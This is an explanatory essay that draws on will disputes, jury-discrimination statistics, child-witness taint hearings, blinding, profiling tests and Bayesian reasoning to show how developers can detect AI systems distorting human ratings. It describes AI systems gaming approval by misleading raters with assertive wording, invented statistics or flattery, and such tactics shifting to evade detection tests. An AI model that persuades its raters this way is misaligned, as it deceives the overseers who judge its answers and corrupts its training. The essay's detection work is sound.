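Courts set aside a will if someone obtained it through undue influence, but the definition and the proof they require differ from one jurisdiction to another. In Wisconsin, according to *Lori Jean Hagerty v. Kay Ellen Hagerty*, a 2019 case, a person who objects to a transfer of property can succeed by proving four things:

- Susceptibility: the person who gave the property away was open to influence, for example because of illness or dependence.
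- Opportunity: the alleged influencer had the chance to use it.
- Disposition: the influencer was willing to do something wrong or unfair to get a share.
- A coveted result: the transfer gave the influencer what they were after.

The case notes in the Wisconsin Legislature's *Chapter 853*, the state's law on wills, add that the fourth element is not proved just because the will benefits the alleged influencer. Otherwise, inheriting from a parent would be enough to prove that element against a child.

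Wisconsin also allows a second way to prove undue influence, which requires a confidential relationship between the two people and suspicious circumstances around the transfer. In a confidential relationship, one person places special trust in the other, as a client does in a lawyer. An objector who uses this method doesn't have to prove that the influencer was willing to act unfairly.

In some settings, a court can presume undue influence from a relationship of trust. The person who benefited then has to show that the giver acted freely. English law has this presumption for lifetime gifts but not for wills, as Lewison explained in *Edwards v Edwards and others* (2007), so anyone who challenges an English will has to prove the influence.

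People who challenge a will also have to prove coercion, because English law lets people use persuasion to obtain a legacy. *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024), a Court of Appeal judgment, quotes a Victorian judge who told a jury that the maker of a will "may be led but not driven". Appeals to affection, gratitude or pity are legitimate. Influence becomes undue when it overpowers someone's will without convincing them.

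The case concerned Anna Rea, who at 85 left her London house to her daughter Rita. Her previous will, almost 30 years old, had divided everything equally among Rita and Anna's three sons. Anna used a wheelchair and depended on Rita for care. Rita had arranged the appointment with the solicitor days after two of the sons stopped helping, and nobody told the sons about the new will while Anna was alive. The trial judge also disbelieved Rita's account of how the will came about. He concluded from eight such factors that Rita had coerced her mother.

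The trial judge gave little weight to two pieces of evidence that Anna had acted freely. Her doctor had asked her whether she was under any pressure, and she had said no. A solicitor had also seen her without Rita on the day she signed. The judge thought the doctor and solicitor had in effect left Anna to certify that she was acting freely. Asking raters whether an AI system steered them has the same weakness.

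Law Journals reports that the Court of Appeal disagreed with him and upheld the will. Newey held that undue influence has to be more probable than any other explanation, so a challenge fails if another explanation is just as likely. According to Myerson's *The Court of Appeal overrules the High Court decision on undue influence*, Newey found that Anna's vulnerability did not show she was unable to think for herself. Most of the other signs were also weak evidence, because they would look much the same if a hurt and grateful mother had rewarded the one child who looked after her.

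The Gazette's *Wills and undue influence* describes a case with stronger signs. Mrs Jones signed a will with no lawyer or doctor involved. Her daughter Ceri denied helping to prepare it, despite evidence that she had. Afterwards, Ceri distanced her mother further from family, friends, social workers and the police. Gratitude doesn't explain that conduct, and the judge found undue influence.

The Law Commission, an independent body that advises the government on law reform, argued in *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) that undue influence is too hard to prove in England and Wales, because it tends to happen behind closed doors and the main witness, the person who made the will, is dead. It proposed letting courts infer undue influence when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it. The person relying on the will would then have to show that the influence probably did not happen. The Commission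 reasoned that this person usually knows most about how the will was made. It left the government to decide whether to adopt the proposal.

### The same signs in AI ratings

A developer could look for counterparts of the four Wisconsin elements:

| Element | In a dispute over a will | In AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | Illness, or dependence on a carer | Raters lack the time or knowledge to check the answer |
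| Opportunity | Time alone with the person making the will | Raters read the system's own argument for its answer |
| Disposition | Willingness to act unfairly | The system uses more persuasive wording when it is wrong |
| Coveted result | The influencer gets the house | Approval rises but correctness does not |

The first two are present in most rating work, so they do little to distinguish distorted ratings from sound ones. The last two are more informative. A developer that found both could adopt the Law Commission's solution and presume the ratings are distorted. Anyone who wanted to train on the ratings would then have to show otherwise, for example with reference answers or a wording experiment.

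The comparison is weakest on the meaning of influence. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators read invented statistics and concluded that a wrong answer was right. English courts would not call this undue influence, because the false evidence convinced the evaluators rather than overpowering their will. English law deals with some lies separately, as fraud. A California statute, as published on FindLaw, comes closer to the developer's concern. It defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. Courts must consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority and tactics, and the fairness of the result, though an unfair result alone is not enough, according to guidance from San Diego State University.

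### Statistics as evidence of a hidden motive

In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court had to infer a motive from numbers. Rodrigo Partida, a Mexican-American convicted by a Texas jury, argued that Hidalgo County had discriminated against Mexican-Americans in choosing the grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges. Jury commissioners picked 15 to 20 people at their own discretion, and a judge then tested whether those people qualified.

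Mexican-Americans were 79.1% of the county's population. Over 11 years the commissioners had summoned 870 people, and only 339 of them, or 39%, had Spanish surnames. The Court compared this with random selection, using the binomial distribution, which describes how many successes to expect in a fixed number of independent draws:

$$\text{expected number} = 870 \times 0.791 \approx 688$$

$$\text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{870 \times 0.791 \times 0.209} \approx 12$$

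The standard deviation measures how far a random draw typically lands from the expected number. The Court noted that a social scientist would doubt that a draw was random if it missed the expected number by more than two or three standard deviations. This draw fell short by about 29 standard deviations, and the probability of a shortfall that large by chance was less than 1 in $10^{140}$.

That figure rules out a random draw from the whole population, but the commissioners were not supposed to draw at random. Grand jurors had to be able to read and write, for instance, and in the census 22.9% of Spanish-surnamed adults over 25 had no schooling, compared with 1.6% of others. A dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Castaneda v. Partida* argued that total population was the wrong baseline because the literacy requirement alone probably disqualified about a fifth of adult Mexican-Americans.

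The majority replied that Mexican-Americans still made up 65% of people over 25 with some schooling. Random selection from that group would be expected to produce about 566 Mexican-Americans. The actual number was 16 standard deviations lower, a shortfall with a probability below 1 in $10^{50}$. The majority based its decision on the timing of the literacy check, which Texas made only after the commissioners had chosen names. It did not rely on the adjusted figure, because no lower court had tested the assumptions behind it.

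Even a perfect baseline would not have shown the commissioners' motive. A lower court had suggested that the commissioners, who came from the wealthier classes, were choosing people like themselves. Because Mexican-Americans were poorer on average, this would also have kept many of them out and produced the same count of surnames. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, Powell objected to treating the disparity as decisive when Mexican-Americans dominated the county's politics. The majority answered that people can discriminate against members of their own group.

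Partida won because of the burden of proof. The Court held that the disparity, together with a selection method that was easy to abuse, made a prima facie case, which is one strong enough to succeed unless the other side rebuts it. Texas called the judge who had appointed the commissioners but never called the commissioners. A simple denial from them would not have been enough, because they needed to explain how they had chosen. The Court stressed that the state might be able to explain similar figures in another case.

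The equivalent test for AI ratings starts with the approval rate expected without distortion. Suppose earlier tests showed that raters approve 40% of a system's wrong answers. In a new batch, they approve 260 of 500 wrong answers that sound confident. The expected number is 200 and the standard deviation is about 11, so the excess is about 5.5 standard deviations. Chance is a poor explanation, but the confident answers may have come from harder questions. Because difficulty could explain the excess, as literacy could in the Texas case, the developer should compare confident and hesitant answers to equally hard questions.

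This version has two weaknesses that the Texas figures mostly lacked. The developer's baseline depends on reference answers that may be wrong, whereas the Texas baseline came from a census that didn't rely on the jury commissioners. Ratings are also less independent than the calculation assumes. If the 500 ratings came from ten people judging each of 50 answers, and ratings of the same answer had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation would be about 21 and the excess only 2.8 standard deviations. Commissioners who compile a list together don't choose independently either, but a shortfall of 29 standard deviations would still be large after correcting for that.

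Small samples are also a problem. In *Joseph Clemmie Moultrie v. Joseph R. Martin* (1982), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit found that one year of jury figures did not support even a marginal inference of discrimination. A developer who looks only at the latest week of ratings could likewise miss a real problem because the sample is too small.

The Constitution forbids purposeful discrimination, so Partida had to prove more than an unequal result. The developer's task is easier in this respect, because the developer needs to know only whether the wording caused the approval, not whether anyone intended it.

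### Testimony shaped by the questions

Even when the person influenced is alive and willing to testify, the influence may have changed what they remember. In 1988 a New Jersey jury convicted Margaret Kelly Michaels, a nursery-school teacher, on 115 counts connected with the alleged sexual abuse of children aged three to five. An appeals court reversed the conviction. *State of New Jersey v. Margaret Kelly Michaels* (Handler, 1994) is the state supreme court's decision on what should happen if prosecutors tried her again.

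The court had transcripts of interviews with 34 children. Investigators had asked 29 of them questions that indicated or strongly suggested that sexual acts had taken place. They told 17 that other children had already reported bad things, and 15 that Michaels was in jail for what she had done. They praised children who accused her, responded badly to denials, and gave mock police badges to those who cooperated. They had failed to record half of the earliest interviews.

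A court cannot compare a child's memory with the original event, so Handler turned to the way investigators had obtained the statements. He required a pretrial hearing, now known as a taint hearing, which works in stages:

1. The defendant has to produce "some evidence" that suggestive or coercive questioning led to the statements.
2. If the defendant does so, the prosecution has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the statements are reliable despite the questioning. It can call experts or point to independent support, such as physical evidence.
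3. If the judge admits the testimony, the jury decides how far to believe it, without being told to defer to the judge's ruling.

The rule starts from the assumption that children are no more or less reliable than other witnesses. Handler compared them to adults who identify a suspect after a suggestive line-up. Both kinds of witness are likely to be completely convinced that they remember correctly, so a jury cannot tell from their sincerity that they are mistaken. Cross-examination can expose a liar, but it is less useful against someone who believes what they say.

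*Child Witness and Presumption Authenticity after State v Michaels* argues that the rule creates a new evidentiary barrier for child witnesses. But a hearing does not always end in exclusion. In a later case described by the New Jersey Courts, a judge heard testimony about a six-year-old's recorded interview with a detective and rejected the defendant's challenge.

A developer could hold a similar hearing for a batch of ratings before training on it. The first stage would look for problems in how the ratings were collected, such as a leading question ("How helpful was this correct answer?"), raters seeing each other's votes, or a bonus paid for agreeing with the majority. If there was even one such problem, the team that wants to use the ratings would have to show in a second stage that they are accurate, perhaps by having new raters judge a sample under neutral conditions.

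Repeated questions and praise, two of the faults in the Michaels interviews, can also affect raters. Handler noted that when an adult repeats a question straight away, a child tends to assume that the first answer was wrong. Raters asked to judge an answer twice may make the same assumption. If a platform tells raters "Most people agreed with you" after a shared error, they may become more confident without any new evidence that they were right. The developer should therefore record raters' confidence before giving any feedback, and shouldn't treat later confidence as evidence of accuracy.

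The analogy fails when the suggestion is part of the AI system's answer. Investigators could have asked the children neutral questions, but raters can't judge an argument without reading it, so a neutral rating form would not remove the argument's influence. However, a developer can have the answer judged by new raters who never saw the contaminated form. A court can't replace a child witness in this way, because nobody else can remember the event for the child, and courts have described the damage to a witness's memory as irreversible.

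### Asking people who saw nothing

Psychologists can check the fairness of a line-up more directly with the mock-witness test. They give the real witness's description of the culprit to people who did not see the crime, show them the line-up, and ask them to pick out the suspect. If all six people in a line-up fit the description, about one mock witness in six should choose the suspect. With 60 mock witnesses, the expected number is 10 and the standard deviation is 2.9. If 25 choose the suspect, the line-up makes the suspect stand out, perhaps because only the suspect has the beard that the witness mentioned.

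The test assesses only the line-up, not what the real witness saw. A witness with a clear memory might choose the right person even from a badly unfair line-up, but that choice is weaker evidence because someone with no memory of the crime could often have made the same one.

A mock-rater test would ask people to judge AI answers without the information needed to judge them properly. In a reading task like that of Wen and colleagues, the mock raters would see two answers with their supporting arguments, but not the passage, and guess which answer is correct. If ordinary raters, who have the passage, mostly choose the same answers as the mock raters, their ratings may depend more on the arguments than on the passage.

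Agreement between mock and ordinary raters doesn't prove this on its own, because style can be a legitimate clue. Someone who knows a subject may write more clearly about it, and mock raters could then find the right answer without the passage. So the developer also needs reference answers. Suppose one answer in each pair is correct, and mock raters pick the correct answer in 50% of pairs but the answer ordinary raters preferred in 70%. The text mock raters can see then helps them predict approval but not correctness.

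Raters may still be responding to the claims rather than the wording. A false answer that sounds plausible, such as that muscle turns into fat, could attract both groups even if it were stated flatly. To separate the two effects, the developer could show some mock raters a version with the key claims blanked out, leaving only the tone and structure. Line-ups don't have this problem because witnesses aren't supposed to consider who looks guilty, whereas raters are supposed to consider whether a claim is plausible.

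### Standards of proof and the cost of mistakes

The cases above use several standards of proof. The ordinary civil standard in England, the balance of probabilities, requires a fact to be more likely than not. Beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction, is the most demanding. Clear and convincing evidence is between the two, and Handler chose it because it would protect defendants without making legitimate prosecutions of child abuse impossible. He reserved the highest standard for serious official misconduct, and thought the investigators in the Michaels case had been badly trained and overzealous rather than dishonest.

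These standards divide the risk of error between the parties. The same idea can be put in numbers for a developer who must decide whether to discard a rating. Let $p$ be the probability that the rating is distorted, $C_{\text{discard}}$ the cost of throwing away a sound rating, and $C_{\text{keep}}$ the cost of training on a distorted one. Discarding has the lower expected cost if

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{discard}}}{C_{\text{discard}} + C_{\text{keep}}}$$

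When the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the "balance of probabilities" standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. Courts don't calculate with such figures, but the formula shows why one standard would not suit every decision.

It would not suit every decision about ratings either. If a sound label costs $5 to replace and a distorted one does $20 of damage, the developer should discard any label with more than a 20% chance of distortion. Dismissing the rater who supplied it needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake harms a person and may remove a good rater. Sending the label for a second opinion costs little and needs hardly any evidence.

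The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In England, a family contesting a will loses if it can't show what happened in private, and the Law Commission's proposal would move some of that risk to the person who inherits. AI developers face a similar choice. If they train on every batch of ratings that nobody has proved distorted, users of the finished system bear the consequences of undetected distortion. If they train only on batches that pass a test, they bear more of the consequences themselves, in delays and discarded data.

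The evidence needed to meet a standard also depends on how likely the conclusion was to begin with. Newey quotes Lord Hoffmann's example of an animal in Regent's Park in London. It takes better evidence to show that the animal was probably a lioness than that it was probably an Alsatian. Baroness Hale later added that the park contains a zoo, and that a lion may be more likely than a dog beside an open lions' enclosure. Newey thought it would usually be right to treat undue influence over a will as inherently improbable, since people who hope to inherit are more likely to rely on affection than on coercion.

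A developer should be slower to make that assumption, because training for approval can reward misleading answers. The developer should base the starting probability on tests of similar systems. Combining that probability with several separate signs of influence is a matter of arithmetic, though courts mostly leave it to judgement.

### One past event or many new ones

A court can't repeat Anna Rea's visit to the solicitor without her daughter's help to see what she would have signed. It has to decide from whatever evidence survives, so a weak inference may determine who gets the house. A developer can run a wording experiment with new raters, so suspicious signs only have to justify running the experiment, even if they don't prove distortion.

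The experiment measures the wording's average effect on raters, but it doesn't establish whether the wording changed any particular rating. The average is usually enough for training, because the reward model learns from thousands of ratings together. It is less helpful when a user says that a chatbot talked them into a bad decision. The user's circumstances at the time may be impossible to recreate, and anyone judging the complaint then has to infer influence on a mind they cannot examine, as a court does.

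## How do scientists detect hidden bias in judgement?

Scientists also study judgements whose causes they can't observe. A doctor who knows which patients took a new drug may see more improvement in them, and a police officer may stop a driver partly because of race, without either realising or admitting it. Unlike courts, scientists can usually choose what to observe. They can hide the suspected cue, look for situations that happen to hide it, check how decisions turned out, or gather several kinds of indirect evidence. A developer can adapt all four methods to AI ratings, though each fails at some point.

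### Hiding who produced the work

People's expectations can influence what they report, which psychologists call an expectancy effect. Medical researchers guard against it by not telling the people who assess patients which treatment each patient received, a practice called blinding. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites earlier reviews in which unblinded assessment exaggerated treatment effects by 27 to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

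In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) used blinding to compare an AI system with sonographers, the technicians who take ultrasound images. Either the AI system or a sonographer first assessed how well a patient's heart was pumping, and a cardiologist then reviewed the assessment without knowing which had made it. According to *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, the cardiologists made substantial changes to 16.8% of the AI system's assessments and 27.2% of the sonographers'. Cardiologists who distrusted AI might have corrected its assessments more often if they had known which ones it made.

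Blinding can fail if people guess what the researchers have hidden. Bang's blinding index measures this by asking them to guess. For work that came from source $X$, the index is

$$B_X = P(\text{guess } X \mid X) - P(\text{guess the other source} \mid X)$$

A "don't know" answer counts as neither right nor wrong. If cardiologists attribute 50 of 100 AI assessments to the AI system and 30 to a sonographer, and are unsure about 20, the index is (50 − 30) / 100, or 0.2. An index of 1 means every guess was right, and 0 means there were equal numbers of right and wrong guesses.

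Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, give the figures for the heart trial. For 1,740 AI assessments, the cardiologists guessed right 557 times and wrong 427, so the index was 0.07. For the sonographers' assessments it was 0.09. Researchers often accept an index between −0.2 and 0.2, but the blinding was not perfect, because both confidence intervals exclude zero and the cardiologists who guessed were right 57% of the time.

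One group's index can mislead if it is read without the other group's. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also analysed an acupuncture trial in which all 42 people who received real acupuncture guessed that they had, which gives an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 people who received a sham treatment also guessed that they had received real acupuncture. Most participants had assumed that the treatment was real.

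A developer can hide which version of an AI system wrote each answer and ask raters to guess. If raters identify the new version's answers much more often than they would by chance, its higher ratings may partly reflect a belief that newer systems are better.

However, a low index would not rule out persuasion, because blinding removes the influence of the label but not of the persuasive text. This is how the trained models could mislead the blinded evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study.

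### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants may also try to produce the result that researchers seem to want. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, analysed demand characteristics, the cues that reveal what that result is. Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology* describes participants tearing up paper for hours, apparently because someone had told them it was an experiment.

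Orne's remedy was to recruit a second group, called simulators, who receive the same cues as the real participants but are not exposed to the influence under study. In hypnosis research, for example, simulators pretend to be hypnotised. If they behave like the real participants, the cues alone could explain the result.

A developer could check a wording experiment with simulators, people who read the instructions and the rating form, are told that some answers are more assertive than others, and predict how raters would respond. Suppose real raters approve assertive wrong answers 20 percentage points more often than plainly worded wrong ones. If the simulators predict a difference of about 20 points, the raters may have guessed the study's purpose and responded as they thought they were expected to. If the simulators predict no difference, that explanation is less likely.

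The method suits hypnosis better than persuasion, because a person can hear a hypnotist's instructions without being hypnotised but cannot read a persuasive answer without being exposed to the persuasion. The simulators therefore have to work from a description, and they miss any clues to the study's purpose in the answers themselves, such as very heavy flattery.

### Decisions made in daylight and after dark

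Researchers can't randomly hide drivers' race from the police, but nightfall does so to some extent. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006), in *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops*, used this in what they called the veil-of-darkness test. If officers use race in choosing whom to stop, black drivers should make up a larger share of stops when officers can see them. The test statistic is

$$K = \frac{\text{odds that a stopped driver is black, in daylight}}{\text{odds that a stopped driver is black, after dark}}$$

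A value above 1 suggests profiling. The researcher doesn't need to know how many black drivers were on the road or broke traffic laws, as long as their share of the drivers at risk of a stop doesn't change with the light.

That share probably does change over a whole day, because people of different races tend to work different hours. In Oakland, California, black drivers made up 49% of all daylight stops and 65% of those after dark. Grogger and Ridgeway therefore used only stops between 5:19 and 9:06 in the evening, hours that are light at some times of year and dark at others. Among these 1,130 stops, the shares were 52% and 57%, so

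$$K = \frac{0.52/0.48}{0.57/0.43} \approx 0.82$$

After adjustment for the exact time of the stop, $K$ was about 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.68 to 1.18. The data gave little evidence of profiling but did not exclude a modest amount. Officers had also failed to report many stops, perhaps 70% early in the study, which would bias the test if reporting varied with both race and daylight.

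The test also understates profiling, because darkness doesn't completely hide race. Suppose an officer who can see that a driver is black is twice as likely to stop them, and officers can see race 80% of the time by day and 40% at night. Then $K$ is $(0.8 \times 2 + 0.2)/(0.4 \times 2 + 0.6)$, or about 1.3 instead of 2. When Horrace and Rohlin (2016) accounted for streetlights in Syracuse, New York, in *How Dark is Dark*, the results shifted towards finding profiling.

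An AI company might find a similar natural experiment in its records. Suppose a software fault made its app display every answer as plain text for two weeks. Before the fault, 60% of thumbs up went to answers written with headings and bold type. During the fault, when users couldn't see that formatting, 50% did. The odds ratio is $(60/40)/(50/50)$, or 1.5, so visible formatting seems to have attracted approval. As in the police test, the company doesn't need to know how many answers went unrated, as long as the mix of users, questions and answers stayed the same.

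Such accidents can hide formatting, a supporting explanation or a system's name, but not an assured tone, because the tone is part of the wording. The result is also harder to interpret than in the police test, because headings may make an answer more useful, whereas a driver's race has no bearing on whether they ran a red light. A randomized wording experiment is better when the developer can run one.

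### Checking how the decisions turned out

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which uses the results of favourable decisions, such as approved loans, to detect bias. If a bank requires more of minority applicants, those who get loans should repay them more often than other borrowers. Researchers apply the same reasoning to police searches. If officers find drugs or weapons less often when they search one group, they may be searching that group on weaker suspicion.

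Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how the outcome test can go wrong. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell the types apart, and search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. Searches then succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers. Under the outcome test, the lower success rate for black drivers suggests discrimination against them, although officers applied the same standard to everyone.

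The error comes from using an average to infer a threshold. Unequal treatment affects marginal cases, the people who barely meet the standard, but the success rate also includes people who far exceed it. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Adding the search rates doesn't solve the problem, because the same figures can result from bias against either group. In another of the paper's examples, police search 71% of one group and find contraband in 39% of those searches, compared with 64% and 44% for a second group. Both differences suggest that officers search the first group on less suspicion. This is the case if they search people in the first group once the chance of guilt reaches 30%, and people in the second once it reaches 35%. But the same four figures can arise if the threshold for the second group is only 25% and guilty and innocent people are easier to tell apart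 in that group.

Simoiu and colleagues therefore developed a threshold test, which estimates both each group's distribution of risk and the standard that officers apply to it. To estimate both, they assumed that the distributions have a particular mathematical form and vary between police departments in a regular way. They applied the test to 4.5 million stops in North Carolina and concluded that infra-marginality can make outcome tests misleading in practice as well as in theory.

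Among the AI answers that raters approved, a developer could compare how often the confident and hesitant ones turn out to be correct. If 70% of the confident answers are correct, compared with 90% of the hesitant ones, raters may be demanding less of confident answers. This test requires checking only the approved answers, which helps when outcomes are known only for advice that people followed.

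This test can raise a false alarm in the same way as the police test. Suppose raters approve any answer they think is at least 60% likely to be right. If the approved confident answers each have a 70% chance of being right and the approved hesitant ones a 90% chance, the success rates will differ even though raters applied the same standard to both.

The test can also miss real distortion. Imagine that raters apply a 40% standard to confident answers and a 60% standard to hesitant ones. The approved hesitant answers all have an 80% chance of being right. Of the approved confident answers, 70% have a 95% chance and 30% have only a 45% chance. Their success rate is

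$$0.7 \times 95\% + 0.3 \times 45\% = 80\%$$

so the two groups look identical.

Persuasion poses a further difficulty because the threshold model assumes that officers estimate the chances correctly, even if they set unequal standards. Persuasive wording can distort the estimate itself, making an answer with a 45% chance of being right seem 65% likely to be right. A rater with a 60% standard then approves it, and the data look as if the rater had lowered the standard. Telling raters to be stricter would not address the cause, because they would still find the wrong answer convincing.

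### Building a case from many observations

Sometimes researchers can neither hide the suspected cause nor find a single decisive comparison. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine aspects to consider when deciding whether an association between an exposure and a disease is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, timing, dose-response, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experiment and analogy. Dose-response, timing and experiment are the easiest to apply to ratings.

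Dose-response means that more exposure goes with more disease. Hill gave these death rates from lung cancer among doctors:

| Cigarettes per day | Deaths per 1,000 per year | Compared with non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1–14 | 0.57 | 8 times |
| 15–24 | 1.39 | 20 times |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 32 times |

Any other explanation has to account for the steady rise as well as the overall difference. A developer could likewise group wrong answers by how many assertive phrases they contain. If raters approve 30% of those with none, 37% with one, 44% with two and 50% with three, it becomes more likely that assertiveness is swaying them. But answers with more assertive phrases may also contain subtler errors, so the developer should compare answers whose errors are similarly hard to spot. The absence of a steady rise is only weak evidence that a feature doesn't bias raters, because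 one compliment may please a rater while five make them suspicious.

Timing matters because a cause has to come before its effect. In RLHF, a style may win approval, and approval makes the next version use that style more. If both increased over several versions, that alone doesn't show which came first. Suppose approval of wrong answers rose in May, after the developer shortened the time allowed for each rating, and the system began inventing statistics only in June. The invented statistics can't explain the rise in May, though they may have caused a later rise.

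Under "experiment", Hill asked whether removing the suspected cause reduces the harm. His lecture described a nickel refinery in South Wales. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, where national rates predicted one, and 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses. The refinery had changed some of its processes in 1923, before anyone recognised the danger. Men who started work after that year had no nasal cancer and no excess of lung cancer.

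A developer can withdraw a persuasive version of the system and see whether raters approve wrong answers less often. The comparison with disease is imperfect because raters may keep habits they formed with the old version. After months of reading fluent, assured answers, they might mark down a plain one they would once have approved. New raters who never saw the persuasive version are therefore the best comparison, like the men who joined the refinery after 1923.

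Hill said that none of the nine considerations on his list could prove or disprove causation, and that none was strictly required. He did not intend them as rules, and *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* calls it ironic that his lecture became famous as a checklist. Hill asked whether any other explanation was at least as likely, which is close to the standard that the Court of Appeal applied to Anna Rea's will. For ratings, the other explanations include better answers, harder questions, new raters and changed instructions.

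### When the source of bias adapts

Most of these methods assume that the source of bias doesn't change when researchers find a way to measure its effects, just as the chemistry of cigarette smoke doesn't. The veil-of-darkness test shows what can happen when people respond to the bias it is meant to detect.

Black drivers who expect the police to watch them more closely may drive more carefully in daylight. Some then commit no offence that would justify a stop, which lowers the black share of daylight stops and hides part of any profiling. Kalinowski, Ross and Ross (2021) found signs of this in *Endogenous Driving Behavior in Tests of Racial Profiling*. At the same time of day, fatal crashes were 1.5 percentage points less likely to involve a black driver in daylight than in darkness, against an overall share of 13%. Among drivers stopped for speeding in Massachusetts and Tennessee, only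 black drivers had lower speeds in daylight, and the difference was largest among the fastest.

The veil-of-darkness test gave a ratio of 1.00 in East Tennessee, which would normally suggest equal treatment. Kalinowski and colleagues fitted a model of drivers and police to the data and estimated that the ratio would have been 1.22 if drivers had not adapted. In Massachusetts, the test gave 1.38, and they estimated 2.74 without adaptation. These estimates depend on the model, but the changes in speed are direct evidence that drivers behaved differently.

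Simoiu and colleagues describe an earlier economic argument that drivers' adaptation could make the outcome test valid. If police search one group of drivers more often, those drivers have a reason to carry contraband less often, until the success rate of searches in each group matches the standard officers apply to that group. But this works only if drivers know how likely they are to be searched and respond rationally.

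An AI system's way of persuading raters can change during training, so an experiment that tests for one kind of bias may miss the kind that replaces it. Suppose a wording experiment finds that assertive phrases raise approval of wrong answers by 20 points. The developer warns raters about such phrases, and the effect falls to two points. Invented statistics may still mislead raters as much as before, so further training would favour those instead, and the proportion of wrong answers that raters approve could return to its old level. Repeating the original experiment would still show a small effect because it measures only assertive phrases. This shift can happen without the system knowing about the experiment, since training rewards whatever raters still approve.

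This is an inference from how training works, and we can't tell from the evidence on drivers how large the effect would be in AI systems. But the experiments by Williams and colleagues showed that test scores can improve while harmful behaviour continues.

Developers are less likely to miss adaptation if they draw new test answers from each version of the system and keep some test results out of training decisions. They should also keep measuring how many wrong answers raters approve, however those answers are worded, because this can reveal tricks that nobody thought to test for. This measurement still requires reference answers that the system hasn't influenced.

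Kalinowski and colleagues also checked whether drivers adapted, by measuring their speeds as well as the number of stops. A developer could similarly record which persuasive features become more common after each change in raters' instructions. If invented statistics appear twice as often in the version trained after raters learned to distrust flattery, the next wording experiment should focus on those statistics.

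## How should several weak signs be combined?

A developer who suspects that ratings are distorted can combine weak signs using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Courts and epidemiologists rely on judgement instead. The calculation is easy, but it is hard to know how much each sign should change the probability and whether two signs are independent.

### Multiplying the odds

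A sign's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is if distortion is present than if it is absent:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{distortion})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{no distortion})}$$

A sign with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence, because it appears equally often whether or not the ratings are distorted. To combine signs, the developer takes the odds of distortion estimated before seeing any of them and multiplies those odds by each sign's ratio.

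Suppose one batch of ratings in ten is distorted, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. In a new batch, approval rises with the number of assertive phrases (ratio 4), raters withdraw many approvals after a fact check (ratio 3), and a few raters complain about being steered (ratio 2). If the signs are independent, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = \frac{24}{9}$$

which is a probability of 24/33, or about 73%. Counting batches gives the same result. The table follows 1,000 of them, with percentages chosen to match the three ratios.

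| | Distorted batches | Sound batches |
|---|---|---|
| All batches | 100 | 900 |
| Those with the first sign (80% and 20%) | 80 | 180 |
| Those that also have the second (60% and 20%) | 48 | 36 |
| Those that also have the third (50% and 25%) | 24 | 9 |

Even the strongest sign would raise the probability only to 31% by itself.

The starting odds matter as much as the signs. If only one batch in 100 is distorted, the same three signs give a probability of about 20%. Someone who looked only at the combined ratio of 24 might think distortion was 96% likely.

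### Signs that share a source

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent among distorted batches and also among sound ones. Otherwise, each ratio has to take account of the signs already counted:

$$\text{LR}_{\text{all}} = \text{LR}_1 \times \text{LR}_{2 \mid 1} \times \text{LR}_{3 \mid 1,2}$$

Suppose all three signs come from the same small group of raters, who were working late that week. Tired raters may rely on tone, change their minds when they see a fact check, and complain more, even if the answers are no more persuasive than usual. Once the developer knows about the first sign, the second might have a ratio of only 1.25, and the third a ratio of 1, which adds no evidence. The combined ratio is then 5, and the probability is 5/14, or about 36%. Multiplying the original ratios would instead give 24, because it would count the raters' tiredness three times.

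Two signs can also be stronger evidence together than their separate ratios suggest. Easier questions could explain a rise in approval, and harder questions could explain a fall in correctness, but neither explains both changes. So the developer should ask which innocent causes could produce all the signs together, rather than each sign separately.

### Searching until a test raises an alarm

An auditor who runs enough tests will usually find something. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a sound batch is

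$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Testing many features also weakens the evidence that an alarm provides. A single test chosen in advance, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16. Suppose instead that the auditor tests 20 features of the answers, and that distortion, if present, affects just one of them, but the auditor doesn't know which. The probability that exactly one test raises an alarm is then about 38% whether or not the batch is distorted. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so a single alarm gives the auditor no evidence about whether there is distortion. Someone who heard about the alarm but not the other 19 tests might apply the ratio of 16 and put the probability of distortion at nearly two thirds.

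The alarm still helps the auditor decide what to test next. If the auditor repeats the test that raised it on new ratings and gets a second alarm, that result has a ratio of 13 and raises the probability from 10% to 59%.

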